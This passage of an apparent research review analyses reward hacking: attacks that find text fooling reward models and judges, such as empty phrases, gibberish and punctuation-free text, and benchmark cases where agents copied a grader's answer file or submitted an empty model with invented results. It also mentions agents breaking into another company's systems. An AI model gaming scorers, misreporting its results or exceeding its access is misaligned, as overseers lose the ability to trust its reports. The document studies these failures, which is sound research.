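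Once the researchers knew of these exploits, they could find more without gradients. They searched 1.5 million short sentences and dictionary entries for phrases close in meaning to three of the known exploits, then tried six of the results on GPT-4o. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." as an answer to half of the GSM8K questions. But the search needed a known exploit to start from, and that came from a training run.

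### A policy trained to attack

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attack policy to find bad responses that a target reward model scores highly. Alongside the target model's score $R_1$, they used the score $R_2$ from a second reward model. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the attack policy's reward was

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x), \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

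Here $T(x)$ is the average target score of the starting policy's responses to that prompt, λ is between 8 and 12, and $C$ is a deduction large enough that the lower line is always the worse outcome.

Suppose λ is 10 and $T$ is 0. A good answer that scores 1 with both models gives the attack policy a reward of 1 − 10 = −9. A bad answer that scores 0.5 with the target and −2 with the second model gives it 0.5 + 20 = 20.5, so the attack policy favors the bad answer. An ordinary policy, rewarded only with the target's score, would favor the good one.

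In the main experiment, the gold scorer was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the target and the second model differed only in the random order of their training data. An attack passed the standard test if the target scored its response above another response to the same prompt and the gold scorer ranked the two in the opposite order. Two similar responses can pass by chance, so the researchers added a strict test. It requires the response to score above the starting policy's average under the target, and more than 1.96 standard deviations below the policy's average under the gold scorer. If gold scores follow a bell curve, only 2.5% of the starting policy's responses score that low.

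For comparison, they trained an ordinary policy for 150 steps, three times as long as it took to reach its best quality. They also tried Textfooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Search | Standard, training prompts | Strict, training prompts | Standard, new prompts | Strict, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack policy | 99.3 | 92.9 | 100 | 100 |
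| Ordinary policy, overtrained | 8.3 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Synonym replacement | 9.6 | 0 | 18.8 | 0 |

The attack policy's results would be a very poor forecast of ordinary training. Much of the policy's success comes from the extra reward for bad writing. When the researchers gave the two models equal weight, the strict success rate on training prompts fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. They also generated four attacks for each prompt and kept the one on which the models disagreed most.

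The ordinary policy could still have gamed the reward model substantially despite its low rates. Suppose training raises a response's score from the target by 3 standard deviations and its true quality by 0.5. Most of the rise in score is gaming, but both scorers rate the response higher than before, so it passes neither test. Bukharin and colleagues observe that the overtrained policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The strict test is especially uninformative about such a policy. Even if the target's scores were unrelated to quality, about 1.25% of the starting policy's responses would pass the test, which is almost the overtrained policy's rate on new prompts.

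Reward hacking looks far more common when milder faults are counted. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Sycophancy rose from 34.1% to 67.6% on a test of whether the model keeps to a correct answer when the user disagrees. The share of programming responses that gamed the unit tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs, rose from 3.8% to 56.9%. A KL penalty reduced these rates to 53.8% and 43.7%. The tasks and reward models differ from those of Bukharin and colleagues, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. But an ordinary policy can evidently game a scorer in more than half of its responses without producing text that looks broken.

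### What the attack policy wrote

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Four people judged the results without knowing which method produced them. The attack policy succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, compared with 20%, 24% and 18% for an overtrained ordinary policy. Synonym replacement, which barely changes a response's meaning, succeeded in 20%, 13% and 18%, about as well as the ordinary policy on two of the three models, so much of the ordinary policy's rate may come from near-ties between responses of similar quality.

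The exploits differed between models. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion one to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion one to text without punctuation.

These exploits seldom worked on another model, partly because the attack policy lost 8 to 12 points of reward for each point the second model gave a response. Training therefore steered away from exploits that worked on both models. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss responses that every model wrongly scores highly. It is likely to miss exploits like "Thought Process:", which fooled multiple judges.

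### Retraining on the exploits

The exploits also serve as training data for a better reward model. In Bukharin and colleagues' method, each round of retraining has three steps.

1. The attack policy generates responses, and a filter keeps those that the target scores above $T(x)$ and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
2. The researchers pair each one with an ordinary response to the same prompt and label the ordinary response as the better one. This needs no human annotators.
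3. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.

After two rounds, the attack stopped working. More pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar to one another. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

In experiments with human preference data, an ordinary policy trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with the old one. In the experiments with a gold scorer, the policy's best quality rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality declined later and less.

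It is a little surprising that this helped at all, since ordinary policies rarely write anything like the attack's responses. One possible reason is that training on any strange text labeled as bad teaches a reward model to give lower scores to text unlike its training data. This explanation is partly supported by a simpler method that used responses to unrelated prompts as the bad examples. It also made training considerably more stable, although less so than the attack's examples did.

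Milder gaming largely persisted after the retraining. When Beigi and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy was still at 47.6% and gaming of unit tests at 36.4%. They argue that two reward models trained on the same data share the same biases, so both give a flattering answer similar scores. Retraining on exploits from their own attack policy, which had a KL penalty to keep it close to ordinary language, gave slightly lower rates of 43.1% and 32.3%. This fits the idea that attacks are more useful when they resemble what a policy would write anyway, but the differences are small, and the researchers were comparing a rival method with their own.

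*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) restricts the search more directly. Its method builds a response one token at a time, choosing from a policy's most likely tokens one that moves the reward model's score in the wrong direction, while also weighing fluency. To find bad responses with high scores, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences. Retraining on the responses it found made reward models more robust on average to changes such as padding and misspelled harmful words.

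Zhao and colleagues made their bad examples from ordinary answers. They had a language model answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labeled it as wrong. They then added these to a judge's 160,000 existing training examples. The new 7-billion-parameter judge wrongly approved their ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and at most 2.9%. It agreed with human judges about as well as before.

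However, most of that improvement came from the existing 160,000 examples. An untrained judge of the same size had an average error rate of 12.6%, and one trained on those examples alone had a rate of 1.1%. The first sentences made more difference to the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. All these figures come from a fixed list of responses, and a policy trained against the new judge might find others that fool it.

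### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The attacks by Bukharin and colleagues mostly produced readable text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that produces text that isn't natural language at all. They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

Their attack policy was a Llama chat model that began by writing ordinary responses. A program then replaced every token with another according to a fixed random table, so "dog" might become "Concat" in every response. The reward model scored only the scrambled text, and GRPO used that score to update the policy. The researchers used no gradients from the reward model and no KL penalty.

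| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled responses before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | |
| Scrambled responses after training | 43.78 | 100% |

When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the trained policy produced scrambled text that kept repeating "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule". The reward model scored this text 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63. Under the formula that converts score differences into probabilities, the difference between the two averages implies odds of about 260 billion to one that a human annotator would prefer the gibberish.

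A second version of the attack used a Qwen policy and looked up its token IDs in the Llama model's vocabulary, which also produces nonsense. Its outputs averaged a score of 33.64 and outscored GPT-5's answers 97.6% of the time. Both versions also outscored GPT-5 on average under a related reward model built on Qwen, with 14.81 and 16.86 to GPT-5's 8.12.

Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers, so the reward model doesn't simply give high scores to strange text. Something specific about the trained policy's output raised the score, and in the second version it depended on length. Those responses averaged about 7 when cut off after 1,792 tokens and above 30 at the full 2,048. A tester who looked only at the first thousand tokens would have noticed nothing alarming.

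### The habit of writing sentences

The scrambling changes which texts the policy is likely to produce at first, but hardly changes which texts it can produce. Each token still has its own replacement, so nearly every text is the scrambled form of some response. An ordinary Llama model writes sentences and almost never writes a page of repeated code words. With the scrambling in place, the reward model receives only gibberish, and readable sentences almost never appear.

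Each search, then, explores the region where it starts. The scrambled policy began with an average score of −18.15 and could have improved greatly by learning to write readable answers, but it found high-scoring gibberish instead. Similarly, an ordinary policy starts out writing sentences, which probably keeps it away from high-scoring gibberish even without a KL penalty.

Zhang and colleagues' results don't prove this, because they report no run with the same policy and reward model without the scrambling. Such a run might have drifted into nonsense. The other ordinary policies support the idea, since they ended with readable flaws such as faulty mathematics, excessive formatting or an empty opening phrase.

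A policy can also lose the habit. Bukharin and colleagues' attack policy started from an ordinary Llama chat model, with no scrambling, and still learned to put gibberish in the middle of its responses. It may have learned this because it got an additional reward for responses the second model scored badly. An ordinary policy doesn't get that reward, but it might also drift toward gibberish if a scorer happened to give slightly odd text slightly higher scores at every stage.

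And the habit restrains only strangeness. "Thought Process:" is perfectly good English.

### When attacks miss and when they overstate

The searches differed in where they started, in what they could change and in what they learned from the scorer.

| Search | Starting text | What it could change | Information from the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by Tiwari and colleagues | flawed solutions | up to 100 added tokens | gradient |
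| Policies of Tiwari and colleagues | ordinary answers | the whole answer | score |
| Policy of Zhao and colleagues | ordinary answers | the whole answer | yes or no |
| Attack policy of Bukharin and colleagues | ordinary answers | the whole answer | score, set against a second model's |
| Search by Pathmanathan and Huang | a response in progress | the next token, from a short list | score so far |
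| Attack policy of Zhang and colleagues | scrambled answers | the whole answer | score |

A successful gradient attack proves that a bad input with a high score exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the scorer is safe unless it searched everything the policy can write. Attacks miss exploits mainly because their rules exclude them. For example, an attack that only adds tokens can't find a shorter answer that scores better, and one that searches for disagreement between two reward models will tend to miss the faults they share.

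Attacks overstate gaming when they find strings that a policy would practically never sample. If a policy gave each token in a 100-token string a one-in-ten chance, the string's probability would be $10^{-100}$. At the same rate, a three-token phrase would turn up once in a thousand responses. Many similar strings may score well, but the policy still has to sample one of them. Attacks also overstate gaming when they add a bonus for poor quality to the reward, which ordinary training doesn't do.

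Access to the scorer's gradient seems to matter less than either of these. Zhang and colleagues reached extreme gibberish using scores alone, while a gradient attack on the Qwen process reward model missed an exploit that was one ordinary sentence. However, all the trained policies in these studies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a more capable policy may start with a wider range of behavior.

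The most useful attack for predicting what a policy will do is probably one that starts from the policy's own responses and can shorten them as well as add to them. Even a simple test, scoring only the first sentence of some ordinary answers, would probably have revealed both of the empty-answer exploits before training began.

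## Do best-response analyses predict too little gaming or too much?

Best-response analyses can predict too little gaming or too much, and a small change in the assumptions can switch the error from one to the other. An invented example with a single feature shows how.

Suppose every response starts at x = 0, and moving from 0 to x costs kx². The score and true quality both equal x up to x = 2 and stay at 2 after that, except between x = 6 and x = 6.5, where a fault in the scorer raises the score to 10 while true quality is 0.

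With k at 0.3, score minus cost on the first stretch is x − 0.3x², which peaks at 0.83 when x = 1.67. Going to 6 would raise the score by 10 but cost 10.8, so the best response is 1.67. Quality has risen as much as the score at that point, so there is no gaming. With k at 0.2, stopping at 2 gives 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, while going to 6 gives 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. The best response is now 6, where the score has risen by 10 with no rise in quality.

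The table adds two other searchers. The local climber starts at 0 and takes small steps as long as each one raises score minus cost. The free attacker has no movement cost and can search the whole line.

| Searcher | End point, k = 0.3 | Gaming | End point, k = 0.2 | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-responding agent | 1.67 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Local climber | 1.67 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Free attacker | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

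Unlike the free attacker, a gradient attack that started from 0 would stop at about 2, even with no penalty for moving. The score is flat between 2 and 6, so the gradient there is zero.

The best response switches from improvement to gaming when the cost k falls below 0.25. An analyst who overestimates k by 8%, putting it at 0.26 when it is really 0.24, will predict a move to 1.92 and no gaming, but the agent will game and move to 6.

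A policy trained by reinforcement learning may match none of the rows, because it has to sample the fault before it can learn to use it. Suppose the policy draws x from a bell curve centered on 0. A draw lands between 6 and 6.5 about once in a billion times if the standard deviation is 1, and about once in 1,300 times if it is 2. At 512 rollouts per step, the first exploit would take two million steps on average with the smaller standard deviation and about three steps with the larger one.

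Honest improvement can shorten the wait. If training first moves the center of the narrow policy from 0 to 2, the chance of hitting the fault rises to about one in 35,000, so the wait falls to about 70 steps. But training can also make a policy's responses more alike. If the standard deviation halves to 0.5 during that move, the policy will in practice never reach the fault.

With k = 0.2, the forecast is 10 points of gaming, far more than a narrow policy shows in a run of ordinary length. Raising k to 0.3 brings the forecast down to zero, but a wide policy does a lot of gaming if the engineers have switched the penalty off.

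### A cost that is slightly wrong

In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) study how much can go wrong when a designer must publish one linear classifier and can't revise it after seeing how people respond. They prove that for any two costs that penalize movement differently, there is a population for which each cost has a perfect classifier, but when each classifier is used under the other cost, one misclassifies a share ε of the population and the other a share 1 − ε. Here ε can be any number up to one half, at which point both classifiers do no better than chance.

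The earlier loan example shows why. The bank set its boundary at 12 because it believed people could move at most 2 points, at a cost of 0.5 a point. Suppose all good applicants start at 10.1 and all bad ones at 9.9. If the bank is right about the cost, every good applicant gets a loan and no bad one does. If a point really costs 0.46, people can move 2.17 points, and the bad applicants get loans too. If it costs 0.54, people can move only 1.85 points, so even the good applicants can't reach 12 and the bank lends to nobody.

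Deliberately guessing a low cost doesn't solve this. A cautious bank that assumes a cost of 0.4 expects people to move 2.5 points and sets the boundary at 12.5. If the true cost is 0.5, this bank also lends to nobody. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that a designer needs some movement, because a good applicant on the wrong side of the boundary corrects the classifier's mistake by crossing it.

This is a worst case. The proof chooses the population after fixing the two costs, and it places the good and bad applicants closer together than the difference in how far people can move. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also work out a gentler case, with two equally common groups whose features follow bell curves. A wrong cost then adds an error of

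$$\Phi(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi(m - e) + \Phi(m + e)\big],$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, m is the distance from each group's center to the midpoint between the groups, and e is the designer's error about how far people can move. Both distances are in standard deviations.

When m is 2, a designer who knows exactly how far people can move gets 2.3% of them wrong. Misjudging that distance slightly does little harm in this case. Being off by half a standard deviation adds 1.4 percentage points to the error rate, being off by one adds 5.7, and being off by two adds 22.7.

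A small error in estimating cost can do a lot of harm, because the farthest it is worth moving a feature is the value of acceptance divided by the cost per unit. Suppose acceptance is worth 1. For a feature that costs 0.5 a unit, an error of 0.01 changes that distance from 2 to 1.96. For a feature that costs 0.02 a unit, the same error can change it from 50 to 100. The estimates therefore need to be most exact for the features with the lowest costs, which are also the ones people are most likely to game. In the examples Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld plot, the added error rises quickly toward one half as the number of features grows.

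An experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2021) suggests that anticipating gaming with the wrong cost is often better than ignoring it. On data where guessing gets 50%, an ordinary classifier was right 81% of the time when nobody changed their features and about 54% of the time once people could. A classifier that anticipated these changes was right about 69% of the time when it assumed the wrong kind of cost and about 80% when it used the right one. The last two figures come from slightly different settings of the true cost, so the comparison is rough, but the classifier with the wrong cost recovered more than half of the lost accuracy.

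An analyst's cost estimate can also start out right and become wrong, because the designer's own decisions may change the cost of a move. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a university that judges applicants by their SAT scores and number of extracurricular activities. The university also chooses a setting ω for each feature, and halving ω doubles the cost of each unit of change in that feature. In experiments on partly synthetic admissions data, a classifier that allowed for this effect was more accurate than one that treated costs as fixed.

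For a trained policy, the penalty for an exploit depends on both the KL weight β, which engineers choose, and p, the reference policy's chance of producing the exploit, which the analyst has to estimate. With β at 0.36, the earlier exploit with a 5-point lead makes up about half of the responses at the optimum if p is one in a million, but 99.9% of them if p is one in a thousand. A sample of 300 responses from the reference policy would most likely contain no example of the exploit in either case, so the analyst couldn't use it to choose between the two forecasts.

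### Actions missing from the list

Even a perfect estimate of costs doesn't help predict an exploit that the analyst never considered. A coding agent can do things that are hard to describe as changes to the features of its answer.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 language models that could run commands and read and write files. Each task had an honest solution, but the setup also left shortcuts open, which Thaman says is common in public benchmarks. In one task, the agent must list the entries in a 50-megabyte log that meet certain conditions. Writing a program to do this takes about eight tool calls, meaning commands or file operations. In one run, OpenAI's o3 instead used two calls to list the task folder, find a file with the grader's precomputed answers, and copy them.

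In another task, the agent had to train a model and report its performance. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and worked out that the script never loaded the model. It then submitted an empty model file with invented results.

An analyst might describe an answer to the log task by its length, format and entries, none of which represents opening the grader's file. A best-response analysis based on these features would miss that exploit whatever costs it assumed, because the exploit isn't among the options.

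R1-Zero exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6%. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, but R1-Zero then went straight into reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on example responses. Thaman calls the comparison observational because everything after pretraining differs, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Still, the gap appears in all four families of tasks, and OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3.

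V3's reported rates in the four families, all between 0.4% and 0.8%, are a little puzzling. Thaman ran ten six-step instances of each family, so one exploit among the 60 steps would be a rate of 1.7%. This discrepancy is much too small to explain the gap between V3 and R1-Zero, but it is a reason not to read much into differences among the models with the lowest rates.

These rates also measure something slightly different from gaming. The answers that o3 copied were correct, so if true quality means correct answers, that run raised both the score and the quality. Thaman records correctness and exploits separately, and a single run can count as both correct and an exploit. R1-Zero's empty model file is a clear case of gaming, because the submission passed the automated check without a working model.

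Unlisted actions can also make it hard to measure how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

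METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Counting those attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. Dropping them gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, R&D World reports. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

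The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, and they differ only in whether cheating counts. The gap gives some idea of how much gaming could inflate a score, though 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

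It is hard to say how often an analyst's list will be incomplete. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the researchers working with them. In one, a system playing a video game sought out in-game drug-induced hallucinations to fake success. In others, models broke constraints of their training environment and did things their developers had thought impossible. But researchers remember and retell such cases because they are surprising, so the collection can't show how many exploits an analyst would have foreseen.

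### A learner that doesn't find the optimum

If the analyst does put the grader's file on the list, an agent that wants its answer accepted and incurs a small penalty for each tool call should copy the file every time, because copying takes two calls instead of eight. The models rarely did this. Across all the log tasks, o3 took shortcuts in 13.2% of cases and R1-Zero in 14.0%, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

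For the log task, the same analysis predicts no exploits if the file is off the list and only exploits if it is on the list. Both predictions look badly wrong. The other log tasks may not have had such an easy shortcut, so 100% is too simple a forecast for the whole group, but this is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

The low rates could have two causes. A model may never look in the folder and so never find the file, which is the sampling problem from the invented example. It may also find the file but leave it alone because earlier training discouraged that sort of behavior. Thaman favors the second explanation for the models with the lowest rates. An analyst could represent this disposition as an extra cost of breaking rules, but would need to measure it before the test, because a cost chosen afterwards to match the observed rate wouldn't predict anything.

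The amount of work an honest solution takes affects how often the models cheat. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and more checks, but the same shortcuts. The median number of tool calls in successful honest solutions rose from 12 to 23. The table gives exploit rates in percent for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
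| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, although the increases for the two Claude models are small enough to be chance. A best-response analysis would correctly predict more exploits when honest work is harder. But it would overestimate how often models exploit, since even R1-Zero avoided the shortcuts in more than three quarters of the hard cases. Thaman, drawing partly on a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, attributes the pattern to how complex the honest solution is relative to the exploit, given what the agent's own search can find.

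Some of the models' written reasoning reads like a comparison of costs. One model wrote that checking the extra folder first would be "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs." Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, and in Thaman's examples the models treat the exploit as ordinary efficiency. This is only weak evidence that the models weigh costs the way an applicant does, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

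One result fits the standard best-response model less well. Thaman also linked tasks into chains, in which each step uses the output of the last. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and rose sharply at five. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. In the standard model, an agent games a rule because it knows the rule, but here exploits became common where the agent could no longer check its own work. Thaman suggests that this uncertainty makes shortcuts more attractive. That seems plausible, but the extra work in longer chains could also explain the rise.

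Designers can change these rates too. When Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code and verified each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models solved 82.8% of tasks with these measures in place, compared with 83.2% before. Some of the measures make an exploit harder and others remove it. An analyst who assumed that exploits were still as easy as before would predict too much gaming in the new environment.

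Thaman tested all of these models after they had finished training, without updating their parameters, so the results show which behaviors they had learned in earlier training. If a developer trained one of them in the same environment and rewarded it for passing the weak checks, a two-call exploit that already appeared in a tenth of its rollouts would probably become more common quickly.

Best-response analyses can predict either too much or too little gaming in actual training runs. An analyst who assumed a policy finds whatever the scorer rewards most would have expected far more severe exploits than Bukharin and colleagues' ordinary policy produced. An analyst who didn't consider very short answers would have missed the Qwen model's one-sentence exploit. A best-response forecast is also the same for every repeat of a training recipe, so it can't account for the differences Deng and colleagues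 found in when gaming began.

### Best responses and advice from language models

Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, made the closest available comparison between best responses and what language models propose. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings: hiring, personal income, law school, loans and public assistance. In each setting, a simple classifier gave every person a score between 0 and 1, and people could put effort into changing some of their features, at a cost that grew with the square of the effort.

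The researchers computed the best response to each classifier. They then gave three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, a description of the setting and asked them how a person with given features should divide their effort, taking both cost and reward into account. The models didn't see the classifier. The table shows how much the average score rose.

| Setting | Best response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
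|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

In 11 of the 15 comparisons, the best response predicted a larger gain than the models' advice achieved. The advice can beat the best response's score because the best response maximizes score minus cost, while a model may recommend more effort than the gain is worth. Xie and colleagues conclude that best responses are a reasonable stand-in for the models' advice when averaged over a population. This fits most of the table but not the loans, where the predicted gain was 9 to 48 times the gain from the models' advice.

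The loan setting is also the only one where we can learn much about gaming. In the income and law school settings, every feature that people could change was causal, so gaming was impossible by design when the classifier also served as the ground truth. In hiring and public assistance, the best response raised true qualification almost as much as it raised the score. For loans, it raised the score by 0.095 and qualification by only 0.001, so 0.094 of the increase was gaming. The same subtraction for the models' advice gives 0.021 for GPT-4o, 0.015 for GPT-4.1 and 0.004 for GPT-5.

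The best response and GPT-5's advice also relied on different features. In the best response, most of the effort went into taking out more real estate loans, which raised the score without making anyone likelier to repay, and some went into *lowering* monthly income. GPT-5 mainly recommended reducing debt and credit use and raising income, as any financial adviser might, and on average its advice left the number of real estate loans almost unchanged. Someone who couldn't see the classifier had no reason to guess that it rewarded additional real estate loans.

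In a second version of the loan setting, a neural network defined who would really repay, while the bank still used the simple classifier. GPT-5's advice raised true qualification by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the best response, but raised the bank's score by only 0.002. An analyst who relied on the best response would have expected a lot of gaming and much less real improvement than the advice produced.

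These models answered prompts without any training against the classifier or scores for their advice, so their answers are more like a policy's first rollouts than its last. If the advice came from a policy in training, suggestions to take out another real estate loan would earn high scores and become more common. How soon this happened would depend on how often the policy made such suggestions at first. GPT-5's average of nearly zero could mean that it sometimes recommended more of these loans and sometimes fewer, or that it never mentioned them, in which case training would initially have no such suggestions to reinforce.

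There appears to be no published experiment that computes the best response to a scorer, trains a policy against that scorer and compares the two. SimHack forecasts training runs, but it learns from other training runs and doesn't use manipulation costs. Thaman studied models that had already finished training, and Xie and colleagues studied models that were never given a score. Björkegren and colleagues tested a best-response forecast, but on people. For the ordinary rule, the forecast greatly overstated the damage from gaming.

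## Can a best-response model be made to forecast a trained policy?

Nobody seems to have compared a best-response forecast with a training run, but Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, have worked out what one could look like. They start from an economic model of employees with several duties, best known from a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test results will do more test practice and less of everything else, because both take up the same working day.

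In Wang and Huang's version, an AI agent has a fixed budget of effort, B, to divide among several dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and conciseness. The quality of dimension i is $g_i(e_i)$, which rises with the effort $e_i$ but ever more slowly. The person who relies on the agent gives the dimension a true weight $w_i$. The scorer gives it a weight $r_i$, but covers only some of the dimensions. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing

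$$\sum_i \tilde w_i\, g_i(e_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i e_i \le B, \qquad \tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if scored} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if unscored.} \end{cases}$$

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the agent follows the scorer instead of what the person wants. Dividing by the true weight gives the distortion index:

$$D_i = \frac{\tilde w_i}{w_i} = \begin{cases} \lambda\, r_i/w_i + (1-\lambda) & \text{if scored} \\ 1-\lambda & \text{if unscored.} \end{cases}$$

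Wang and Huang prove that unscored dimensions get less effort than they would in the ideal division, which maximizes true quality. The agent divides its effort so that one more unit would be worth the same to it in every dimension. Unscored dimensions have the lowest index, so if they got their ideal amount, every scored dimension would get more than its ideal amount, and the total would exceed the budget.

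### A worked example

Suppose λ is 0.5 and accuracy, user satisfaction and conciseness each have a true weight of 1. The scorer's weights are 0.5 for accuracy, 2 for satisfaction and 0 for conciseness. The indices $\tilde w_i$ are then 0.75, 1.5 and 0.5. If quality grows as the square root of effort, the agent's effort on each dimension is proportional to the square of its index. The squares are 0.5625, 2.25 and 0.25, so satisfaction gets 73% of the effort. The table repeats the calculation for two other values of λ.

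| | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Conciseness | Loss of true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal division | 33% | 33% | 33% | none |
| λ = 0.1 | 31% | 41% | 28% | 0.4% |
| λ = 0.5 | 18% | 73% | 8% | 9% |
| λ = 0.9 | 8% | 92% | 0.3% | 26% |

With a budget of 1 and λ at 0.5, the score is 1.93, compared with 1.44 under the ideal division, and true quality is 1.57, compared with 1.73. This is gaming with damage, and it resembles sycophancy, one of Wang and Huang's examples. If human raters can't tell an unwelcome correct answer from a pleasing wrong one, a reward model trained on their ratings will overweight satisfaction.

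An analyst can rank the three dimensions without knowing λ, because the ranking depends only on $r_i/w_i$. The size of the distortion does depend on λ, as the table shows. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation. This requires a trained agent, so a forecast made before training would have to use a λ estimated from earlier runs.

The size also depends on how bad an outcome can get in the model. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) also assumed limited resources and an incomplete goal, but they found conditions under which continued optimization makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. In Wang and Huang's model, an agent can neglect a dimension but can't push its quality below zero.

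### Problems with the index

Wang and Huang also claim that, when all dimensions have the same $g$, a scored dimension gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1. This is wrong because the dimensions compete for one budget. If the scorer's weights in the example were 1.2 for accuracy and 3 for satisfaction, accuracy would have an index of 1.1 but get only 22% of the effort, short of a third.

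The cutoff at 1 can't mean much for a reward model, since its scores have no natural unit. Doubling both of the scorer's original weights and lowering λ from 1/2 to 1/3 leaves the agent's division of effort unchanged, but changes the indices from 0.75, 1.5 and 0.5 to 1, 2 and 0.67. Only the ratios between indices matter, and even those rank effort correctly only if the true weights are equal. If accuracy had a true weight of 4 with the same index of 0.75, it would get more effort than satisfaction.

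Wang and Huang argue that each pair of an agent's tools can add a new way for the work to go wrong, so the number of dimensions grows roughly as the square of the number of tools. If evaluation budgets grow more slowly than that, the scored share of quality shrinks toward zero. They infer that gaming becomes worse without limit, but their proof shows only that distortion exists, not that it grows as the scored share shrinks. In the square-root model, with λ at 0.5, equal true weights of 1 and a single scored dimension that the scorer weights at 2, the loss of true quality falls from 13% with four dimensions to 2% with a hundred. It falls because the agent with a hundred dimensions puts 92% of its effort into the ninety-nine unscored ones, in the right proportions. The loss would grow if the scorer's weight on its one dimension grew with the total number of dimensions, so the conclusion may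 still be true of some systems.

Wang and Huang say that an analyst can compute the scorer's weights before deployment by differentiating the reward model. But differentiation directly gives only how the score changes with the numbers that represent the text. To learn how the score changes with accuracy, the analyst still has to find a change to the text that alters accuracy and nothing else. And where the score isn't a plain weighted sum, their formula uses the score's slope at the point where the agent ends up, but that point is what the analyst is trying to forecast.

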